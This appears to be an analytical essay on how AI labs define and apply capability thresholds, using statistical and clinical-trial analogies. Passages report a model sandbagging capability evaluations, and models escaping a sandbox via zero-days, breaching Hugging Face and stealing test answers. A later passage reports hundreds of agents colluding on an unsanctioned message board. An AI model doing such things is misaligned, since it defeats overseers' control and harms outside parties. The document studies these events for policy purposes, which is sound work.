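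The word "any" could mean that automating one team's work is enough (an OR across teams) or that the model must be able to automate each team's work (an AND). The recommended security is very strict, which suggests the AND reading. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by referring to all of its researchers.

All three companies use some version of the same two ideas, but they join them differently.

| Developer | Replacement | Acceleration | How they are joined |
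|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Either one crosses the threshold |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either one crosses the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A model can automate the work of any team improving AI | Use of the model has substantially sped up progress | Two separate levels |

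Suppose AI doubles the pace of research at all three companies but cannot yet replace the researchers. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up that its Critical threshold requires. Google DeepMind would probably have reached its acceleration level, though "substantially" is open to interpretation, but not its automation level.

### What AND and OR do to errors

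The choice between AND and OR also affects how often imperfect tests lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a developer has four tests, each of which flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. OR misses a dangerous model only if all four tests do, and the chance of that is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. But it flags a safe model if any test does, with a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34.4%. AND flags a model only if all four tests do, which happens to 41% of dangerous models (0.8<sup>4</sup>) and 0.01% of safe ones (0.1<sup>4</sup>).

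| Rule for flagging a model | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 80% | 10% |
| At least one of four (OR) | 99.8% | 34.4% |
| At least two of four | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| At least three of four | 81.9% | 0.4% |
| All four (AND) | 41.0% | 0.01% |

An AND rule misses more than half of the dangerous models, even though each test detects four in five. An OR rule misses almost none but flags a third of the safe ones. Requiring at least two or at least three of the four tests to be positive misses fewer dangerous models and flags fewer safe ones than a single test does, but none of the thresholds described above uses such a rule.

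Which rule is best depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. If 5 models in 100 are dangerous, OR is better than AND once a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The two-of-four rule is the best in the table if a miss is between about 6 and 216 times as bad, and OR is the best above that. A developer worried about a catastrophe could reasonably put the ratio above 216, so the false alarms alone do not rule out OR.

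These figures assume that all four tests measure the same danger. If each test covers a separate path to harm, a model may be dangerous on one path and harmless on the other three. OR then flags it 85% of the time, the two-of-four rule 22% and AND less than 0.1%. If the tests instead cover four steps that an attacker must complete, a model that has mastered only three is safe, but OR wrongly flags it 99% of the time, compared with 5% for AND. Developers should therefore decide whether their tests cover paths or steps before they choose a rule.

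OpenAI's definition of its High cybersecurity threshold offers alternatives, but its tests for that threshold are joined with AND. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm by either of the two named routes, and found that each attack required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently. It paired each skill with a benchmark and treats excelling on all three benchmarks as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. If every serious attack needs all three skills, joining the tests with AND is right. But the past attackers presumably relied on human labour, and an AI system that can make thousands of cheap attempts might not need to be so consistent.

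Under an AND rule, a small difference in the weakest component can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI had kept an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark paired with consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The models differed much more on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. Those results were also part of the evidence, but under an AND rule a strong result on one test cannot make up for a weak one on another.

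GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Irregular, a security lab, also tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which measures the ability to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. Adding that benchmark to the AND rule would have kept GPT-5.3-Codex below the threshold, and OpenAI might not have treated it as High. The model would still have met an OR rule with the added benchmark, because it had passed the other three tests.

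### When tests fail together

Assuming that tests err independently is optimistic, because they often share weaknesses. Suppose that for half of all models the four tests always agree, as if they were one test, and for the other half they err independently. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.5, both among dangerous models and among safe ones.

| | Independent tests | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical tests |
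|---|---|---|---|
| OR: dangerous models flagged | 99.8% | 89.9% | 80% |
| OR: safe models flagged | 34.4% | 22.2% | 10% |
| AND: dangerous models flagged | 41.0% | 60.5% | 80% |
| AND: safe models flagged | 0.01% | 5.0% | 10% |

As the tests become more correlated, AND and OR give more similar results, until four identical tests do no better than one. Correlation most weakens the main advantage of OR, which is that it rarely misses a dangerous model. OR misses 0.16% of dangerous models when the tests are uncorrelated, but about 10% at a correlation of 0.5. AND no longer avoids nearly all false alarms, but it catches more dangerous models. Highly correlated components weaken a composite endpoint in a similar way.

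Poor elicitation is one source of correlation, because it can lower a model's scores on every test at once. Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, could do the same. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about its capabilities, for example in biology or chemistry. If a model is sandbagging, ten tests run with the same tools may give a developer little more evidence than one. Tests by different teams, with different tools and methods, are more likely to fail independently.

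### Whether the joined conditions belong together

A threshold that uses OR meets the three conditions for a sound composite if its alternatives are equally grave, a model is unlikely to reach one of them long before the others, and the same safeguards suit all of them.

Google DeepMind recommends stricter security for automation (level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND) than for acceleration (level 3). It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who stole only a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) would gain less. A stolen model that could fully automate research might let the thief quickly reach far more powerful AI. Anthropic recommends the same security for either, roughly in line with RAND's level 4, but it presents this as a goal for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone.

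If Google DeepMind is right about the difference, Anthropic's threshold combines conditions that are not equally serious. This makes the threshold more cautious, because acceleration alone is enough to require the stricter security. But if Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, it would need to say which condition it had met. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether its models could replace its researchers or were only helping them work faster.

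There is a good case for using OR here because the alternatives may be two signs of the same danger, and it then matters less if one is more serious than the other. In its Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI explicitly labels the superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" of fully automated AI research and the fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" of it. The logic resembles that of the intravenous-drip trial that counted either leakage or inflammation.

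A model seems likely to meet Anthropic's acceleration condition before the replacement condition. Replacement requires models to do everything the researchers do, including the tasks that are hardest to automate, but progress could double while people still do those tasks. If AI did 80% of the work in negligible time, the same staff could in principle get through five times as much. A chip shortage that held back progress could reverse the order, since models might then replace the researchers without doubling the pace.

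For OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, it is harder to predict which condition a model will meet first. The zero-day condition requires the model to succeed against many systems and at all severity levels. The other requires it to invent an attack strategy and carry it out. A model could be excellent at finding flaws but poor at running a long operation, or it could combine ordinary flaws in a new way. When OpenAI announced the Astra finding, its summary closely followed the zero-day condition.

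OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology contains a clearer mismatch. A model reaches it by either enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the full production of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. The framework describes the associated risk only as spreading the ability to create a *new* threat that could kill millions, so automated production of a known, regulated agent meets the threshold without matching that description. Such production may be just as dangerous, but the framework gives no argument that it is.

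Each of these thresholds triggers the same safeguards whichever of its alternatives a model meets. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting development when a model reaches Critical through any of them. That is reasonable as an immediate response, but the longer-term protections may need to differ, since limiting who can search for unknown flaws is a different task from stopping an AI system in the middle of an attack.

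### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The accusation mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, had required large AI companies since January to follow their own published frameworks, with possible fines in the millions of dollars.

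The argument depended on a table in the framework with separate columns for capability thresholds, associated risks and safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the risk column describes models that could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as the isolated environments it runs them in. According to that column, such models could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient for a threat such as a cyberattack. The safeguards column of the same row calls for protections against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment but does not mention autonomy.

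The two sides therefore read the rule as follows:

- **The critics:** High cybersecurity capability → misalignment safeguards.
- **OpenAI:** High cybersecurity capability AND long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI said in the system card published with the model that it had recently realised the existing wording was ambiguous. It said it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when both capabilities were present, and concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them because the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

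The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Safeguards are supposed to address specific risks, and the risk column connects this one to autonomy. If a model cannot act for long without direction, it is less able to escape its controls, so the extra protection would achieve less.

But the text supports the critics. The column that lists what OpenAI must do contains no AND. The framework also has a separate table for capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, and its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity. OpenAI could answer that this instruction applies only to models with long-range autonomy because it appears under that heading, but the condition includes no such limit. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability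 among the claims a company can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. On that approach, OpenAI would still have to produce the report, and would present the model's limited autonomy as an argument in it.

If the critics' reading was right, OpenAI had released the model without meeting a requirement of its own framework. The system card describes a monitoring system that reviewed internal use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

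OpenAI's reading also made the outcome depend on a capability it could not measure well. According to the system card, the company had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on expert judgement and proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The evidence was mixed. The model's failure on CyScenarioBench suggested limits, but OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

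When a threshold requires every component to be met and one has not been measured, a company can easily avoid the safeguards by treating the lack of proof as a condition not met. OpenAI took the opposite approach to the cybersecurity threshold itself, assuming the model was High because it could not rule that out. If it had applied the same rule to autonomy, OpenAI might have needed the safeguards under both readings.

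OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning the company's compliance, after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing a new version in August. To settle the question raised in February, that version would have to state in the safeguards column whether autonomy is a condition and how OpenAI will decide when a model has it.

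## Wording a threshold so that readers agree

Cardiologists have long argued about how to define a heart attack in a patient who has just had a heart procedure, and their argument resembles the disputes over AI thresholds. In several large trials, the choice of definition decided which treatment looked better.

### Heart attacks after a heart procedure

When heart muscle dies, it releases proteins into the blood. Doctors usually measure either the enzyme creatine kinase-MB (CK-MB) or troponin, which is more sensitive. But putting in a stent or operating on the heart also injures some muscle, so a raised reading afterwards is common and may mean little. Trialists therefore have to specify which protein to measure, how far above the normal limit it must rise, and whether the patient also needs supporting signs, such as changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a scan that shows damaged muscle.

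These choices can change a trial's result. The SYNTAX trial compared stents with bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries, in patients with severe coronary disease. *Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction following Elective Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* gives the trial's results under two definitions. The Universal Definition, an international standard, requires supporting signs. The definition from the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions (SCAI) relies on the blood test alone for most patients, with the same cut-off after either procedure.

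| SYNTAX patients affected | Stents | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack around the procedure, Universal Definition | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Heart attack around the procedure, SCAI definition | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Major heart or stroke event within five years, Universal Definition | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Major heart or stroke event within five years, SCAI definition | 38.4% | 36.6% |

For the same patients with the same illnesses, bypass surgery is clearly better than stents under the Universal Definition and about equal to them under SCAI's.

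### The EXCEL trial

EXCEL compared the same two treatments in 1,905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies much of the heart. Abbott Vascular, which made the stents, paid for the trial. The composite endpoint was death from any cause, stroke or heart attack within three years. The investigators wanted to show that stents were non-inferior to surgery, meaning that the rate of these events would be at most 4.2 percentage points higher with stents, a margin fixed in advance.

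Their protocol defined a heart attack around the procedure differently from the Third Universal Definition, the version current for much of the trial.

| | EXCEL protocol | Third Universal Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | CK-MB | Troponin |
| Cut-off after stents | 10 times the normal limit, or 5 times with supporting signs | 5 times, always with supporting signs |
| Cut-off after bypass | The same | 10 times, always with supporting signs |

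At three years, 15.4% of stent patients and 14.7% of surgical patients had reached the composite endpoint. The difference was 0.7 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of 4.0, just inside the margin. *Five-Year Outcomes* (Stone, Kappetein and colleagues, 2019) reported the final results.

| Outcome | Stents, 3 years | Bypass, 3 years | Stents, 5 years | Bypass, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
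| Death, stroke or heart attack | 15.4% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 19.2% |
| Death from any cause | 8.2% | 5.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Stroke | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Heart attack | 8.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Repeat procedure for poor blood supply (not in the composite) | 12.6% | 7.5% | 16.9% | 10.0% |

The five-year difference in the composite was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval extended to 6.5 points, well past the margin the investigators had set for three years. The five-year result is therefore weaker evidence that the treatments are equivalent.

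The three-year figures for heart attack look almost equal because two differences cancelled out. Heart attacks around the procedure affected 3.8% of stent patients and 6.0% of surgical patients, while later heart attacks affected 4.3% of stent patients and 2.7% of surgical patients. The protocol definition determined only the first pair of numbers, so a definition that counted fewer cases after surgery would have moved the three-year figures further apart.

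### The dispute over EXCEL

In October 2019, David Taggart, an Oxford surgeon who had chaired EXCEL's surgical committee, told a meeting of European heart surgeons that the trial had reached the wrong conclusion because it used the wrong definition. Cardiovascular News' *EACTS 2019* reported that he had withdrawn his name as an author over the conclusion. In December, the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast criticism of the trial based on unpublished three-year results under the Universal Definition. *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction* reports that the surgeons' society, EACTS, estimated that under this definition heart attacks around the procedure would be 80% more common with stents than with surgery.

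EACTS and the European Society of Cardiology jointly issued a treatment guideline in 2018. On December 7, 2019, the EACTS council voted unanimously to withdraw support for the guideline's recommendations on left main disease. Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL* lists the council's reasons, including the unpublished heart attack figures and the better five-year survival after surgery. The council had considered an analysis by Nick Freemantle, who led the 2003 survey of composite endpoints and whom the BBC had asked to examine its findings. The American Association for Thoracic Surgery called for the release of all the trial's data. The Hospitalist reported that the European Society of Cardiology continued to support the whole guideline but hinted that this might change.

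The EXCEL leadership (2019) replied at length. It gave these reasons for rejecting the Universal Definition:

- **Supporting signs are harder to find after surgery.** Bandages get in the way of an ECG, a patient on a ventilator cannot describe chest pain, and surgeons almost never order scans of the arteries afterwards. A rule that requires such signs may therefore miss heart attacks in the surgical group.
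- **The cut-offs differed between the procedures.** The Universal Definition's own authors had described them as arbitrary.
- **Small rises did not predict death.** In EXCEL's data, only a CK-MB reading of at least 10 times the limit was associated with later death. The leadership put the ratio of troponin rises to CK-MB rises at about 7 to 1. By that ratio, a troponin reading of 10 times its limit corresponds to a CK-MB reading of only about 1.4 times.

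The leadership also denied changing the definition halfway through the trial and withholding results. The first and last versions of the protocol contained the same definition, and Taggart had since dropped his claim that it had changed. The protocol did list heart attacks under the Universal Definition among about 35 secondary endpoints, but it made troponin tests optional, and hospitals ran them for only a minority of patients because of the cost. The leadership said the figures given to the BBC were inaccurate and came from an attempt to mix the two blood tests, which it considered unsound. In *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, Taggart (2020) answered each point and called the opening statement "disingenuous".

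The leadership argued that most of the excess deaths with stents were from cancer and infection years after the procedure, and that the excess was probably due to chance. It also cited a combined analysis of four trials with 4,394 patients, which found no significant difference in five-year mortality.

The investigators later applied the Universal Definition using CK-MB in place of troponin. The number of heart attacks counted around the procedure fell substantially for surgery but stayed about the same for stents, which reversed the comparison. According to a petition to the leaders of EACTS, *Revise the EACTS/ESC left main coronary artery guidelines* (2020), a July 2020 letter from the leadership showed significantly more heart attacks with stents over five years.

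That supports the surgeons' claim that the choice of definition mattered, but the reanalysis also supports the investigators' reason for choosing theirs. Heart attacks that met the protocol definition were associated with five-year mortality after both procedures, while those that met the Universal Definition were associated with it only after surgery. When a joint task force of the two societies reviewed the recommendations in 2022, it used the Universal Definition for trials that had the data and each trial's own definition for the rest.

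Both definitions were clear. Two cardiologists with the same blood results would nearly always agree on whether a patient met EXCEL's definition. The argument was about whether that definition picked out the right patients, which precise wording cannot settle. The more avoidable failure was that the investigators promised a result under a second definition without requiring hospitals to collect the blood tests for it.

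### ISCHEMIA: one trial, two definitions

ISCHEMIA handled the problem better. It randomly assigned 5,179 patients with stable coronary disease either to an early invasive strategy, with stents or surgery where feasible, or to drugs alone at first. The composite endpoint was death from cardiovascular causes, heart attack, or hospital admission for unstable angina, heart failure or resuscitated cardiac arrest.

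*Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) reported its composite endpoint under two definitions of heart attack, both specified in advance. For heart attacks around a procedure, the primary definition had higher cut-offs, with CK-MB as the preferred marker. The secondary definition used troponin, with cut-offs similar to those in the Universal Definition, and a high enough reading could count as a heart attack without other signs.

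| Time | Definition | Invasive | Drugs first | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Primary | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.0) |
| 6 months | Secondary | 10.2% | 3.7% | 6.5 (5.2 to 7.9) |
| 5 years | Primary | 16.4% | 18.2% | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.0) |
| 5 years | Secondary | 21.2% | 19.0% | 2.2 (−0.7 to 5.2) |

At five years, the invasive strategy looks slightly better under one definition and slightly worse under the other, though neither difference is statistically significant. Deaths were almost identical, at 145 and 144. Maron and colleagues said in the abstract that the findings were sensitive to the definition, so readers learned this from the paper rather than from a leak. The main conclusion, that there was no evidence the invasive strategy prevents these events, held under both definitions.

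### Undefined words in AI thresholds

AI thresholds mostly use adjectives where the definitions in these trials used numbers, so two careful readers can understand the same threshold differently. In the examples below, the first two terms come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the others from OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The readings are illustrations and don't come from either company.

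| Wording | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly" help | Any improvement that testers can detect | At least double the chance of success |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | Any science or engineering degree | A degree with laboratory training in biology or chemistry |
| "many" systems | More than a handful | A large share of the systems the model attacks |
| "hardened" | The owner installs updates promptly | Staff also watch for intruders and respond |
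| "all severity levels" | The model can exploit flaws at every level, including the worst | The model is not limited to minor flaws |

The word "significant" matters most in thresholds for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the thresholds of six member companies and found that they all depended mainly on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. Every company qualified the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledged that developers must use their own judgement about how much help is too much. It warned that this could make companies hard to compare and suggested that they agree on a meaning. But its own account of when a model crosses the threshold refers to assistance that "meaningfully reduces" the expertise, resources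 or time an attacker needs, which still doesn't specify how much help is too much.

Suppose 10% of novices complete a simulated task with internet search alone and 15% complete it with a model, a rise of five percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. Two readers who agree on every detail of the study could still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold, because one thinks any real improvement is significant and the other expects the success rate to double.

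A definition can narrow the range of readings without settling on a single number. When the Forum made its comparison in May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both specified a baseline. Anthropic used its 2023 baseline, and OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. Anthropic also assessed uplift for attackers who had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Its version 3.1 gives "undergraduate STEM degrees" as an example of a basic technical background, but the threshold itself specifies no budget or time limit.

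Some words may be better left loose, because a word such as "significant" lets a developer respond to a danger it did not foresee. Anthropic says in version 3.1 that it cannot yet specify very precisely in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that fixed a number too early might commit itself to a measure that many experts reject, as the EXCEL investigators did.

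This defence works for vagueness but not for ambiguity. "Significant" is vague because no sharp line separates a small improvement from a significant one. "All severity levels" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings, and the drafter presumably had one in mind. Choosing between them in advance takes little effort.

### Did the Hugging Face breach meet the Critical definition?

Two OpenAI models had escaped from a locked-down internal test environment, the company revealed in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had not. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they stole the answers to the test, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company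 has ...* (Nolan, 2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) later reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal answer keys.

OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Several safety experts told Nolan that the breach appeared to put the models at Critical, the level that requires OpenAI to halt development. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, the group behind the February complaint, said a plain reading of the definition supported this. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and chained several zero-day exploits. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model looked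 "awfully like" it met the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed that.

Johnson also pointed out that the definition refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", which left it unclear whether the exploits used in the breach qualified. OpenAI might argue, for instance, that a model must also show it can take control of the kernel, the deepest level of a computer's operating system. Oddly, a strict reading would also exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, because it had not shown the minor ones.

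Other words in the same condition are at least as hard to apply. The models broke out of one company's test environment and into another company's systems, which is too few to count as "many" systems. Whether Hugging Face's systems were "hardened" or "critical" is also debatable. However, the threshold concerns what a model can do, not only what it did in one episode, and a model that broke into two systems in a weekend might be able to break into hundreds.

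The critics had a better argument under the definition's other condition, which is met when a model plans and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. That condition doesn't include the words "many" or "all severity levels", and an attack that continued for days without human direction comes close to meeting it. It is still unclear whether the strategy was novel and whether the target was hardened. METR's findings raise another doubt, because the definition refers to "a model" and does not explain how to judge hundreds of copies working together.

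OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said that the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review with external advisers and that the company would publish a technical report. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the company had not treated GPT-5.6 Sol as Critical in July.

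Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if this did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. OpenAI could follow ISCHEMIA's example and report a model's classification under both readings of a disputed phrase. If the model is below Critical under both, the ambiguity doesn't affect the result. If the classifications differ, outsiders can see that the company's decision depends on how it reads that phrase.

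### How Anthropic repaired "doubling"

Some ambiguities are easy to fix once somebody notices them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 24, set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After its release, readers pointed out that the language about doubling the rate of progress could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

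In the illustration from the previous section, progress grows with the square root of research effort, so doubling productivity speeds up progress by only about 41%. The same model could therefore be over the threshold if readers take it to mean productivity, but well short of it if they take it to mean the rate of progress.

Version 3.1 took effect on April 2, 37 days after version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained in a public note that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The new text includes a worked example and a sentence that rules out the productivity reading. Naming the rejected meaning lets readers who had assumed it see their mistake immediately.

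Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. But the same revision made replacing all the company's researchers another way to cross the threshold, and changed the baseline from progress in 2018–2024 to the progress expected without significant help from AI. These changes may be improvements, but they do more than explain what "double" means. If a developer listed clarifications and substantive changes separately, it would be easier to check which models each affects.

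### A test for drafters

In both the February dispute and the Anthropic case, outside readers found the problem only after publication. A company could look for such problems before publishing by asking two groups to apply a draft threshold to the same set of case files. Each file would give the test results of a real or invented model, explain how the testers obtained them and describe any relevant incidents. One group could be employees, who may know what the drafters meant, and the other could be outsiders, who have only the text. The groups would separately decide whether the model in each file has crossed the threshold.

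The percentage of files on which the groups agree is a misleading measure, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of files on which the groups agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if each group kept its overall rate of "crossed" answers but assigned them to files at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

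Suppose the groups classify 40 files and give these answers:

| | Outsiders: crossed | Outsiders: not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company: crossed** | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Company: not crossed** | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| **Total** | 12 | 28 | 40 |

They agree on 28 files, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.70. The company group answers "crossed" for 40% of files and the outsiders for 30%. By chance, both would say "crossed" 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3) and "not crossed" 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the groups' agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

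Suppose the drafters replace "many hardened systems" with "at least five of the ten systems on a published list", and two new groups classify the files. Both groups say "crossed" for 12 files and "not crossed" for 24. They disagree on the other four, with each group saying "crossed" for two. Agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.78. On Landis and Koch's much-quoted 1977 scale, agreement moves from "fair" to "substantial", though the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary.

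With 40 files, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval around the first kappa runs from about 0.04 to 0.66, and 200 files would narrow it to about 0.21 to 0.49. Kappa also depends on which files are chosen. If nearly all of them describe weak models, the groups might agree that the model has not crossed the threshold in 36 of the 40 files and disagree on the other four, with each group answering "crossed" for a different two. They would then agree 90% of the time, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Drafters should therefore include plenty of cases on both sides of the threshold, especially close to it.

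A high kappa would not have prevented the EXCEL dispute, because readers can apply a definition consistently and still think it the wrong one. Drafters can check for this by asking both groups, before they see the threshold, which of the models they would want stronger safeguards for. The threshold is in the wrong place if the groups apply it consistently but it keeps excluding models they wanted stronger safeguards for.

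The groups should also judge each condition separately, so that the drafters can calculate a kappa for every phrase. A file based on the Hugging Face breach would be a good first case for OpenAI's Critical threshold. Two groups would probably agree that the models acted without human help, but they might well disagree about "many", "hardened" and "all severity levels".

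## Deciding when the evidence shows a crossing

Developers cannot test most capability thresholds directly. No company can ask a novice to build a biological weapon to see how much a model helps. Testers use proxies, which are safer tasks that require some of the same abilities, and the developer must then infer from the scores how much the model would help with the real task.

### How scores become a verdict

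OpenAI's assessment of Astra in biology illustrates the usual steps. OpenAI's High threshold covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company suspects that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up through practice and rarely write down. It therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared each score with a cut-off based on human experts' performance.

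| Questions about | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so they may refuse questions they could answer. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper bound on what the model knows. On the tacit knowledge test, whether Astra is above or below the cut-off depends on how refusals are counted. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would have scored about 86% on that test, still above the cut-off.

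Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. This conclusion required judgement because the cut-offs show how Astra compares with experts at answering questions, while the threshold concerns how much the model helps novices do laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledged that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function. Astra fell short of all four cut-offs, so the company concluded it need not treat the model as Critical. OpenAI set three of these cut-offs partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes them as preliminary.

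A developer can allow for such uncertainty by leaving a safety buffer, so that tests give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first framework called for a buffer large enough that a model could be scaled up sixfold before it reached the dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence.

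### What 30 attempts can show

Evidence can show that a model is below the threshold, which rules it out, or above it, which rules it in. Often it shows neither, especially when testers can run only a few dozen attempts.

Suppose a model tries a hacking task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

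$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, testers can rule out a success rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a lower one. A 9.5% success rate may still be dangerous, because an attacker who ran the model 50 times would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper bound to 1%, testers would need to see 299 attempts all fail.

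Now suppose that the cut-off is a 50% success rate and the model succeeds 18 times out of 30, or 60%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96. With 18 successes in 30, the interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The true rate could easily be on either side of the cut-off, so the test settles nothing.

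| Successes in 30 attempts | 95% interval | Finding against a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17% to 48% | Below |
| 18 | 42% to 75% | Undecided |
| 21 | 52% to 83% | Above |

Any result from 10 to 20 successes is inconclusive. If the model kept succeeding 60% of the time, the testers would need nearly 100 attempts to show that it was above the cut-off.

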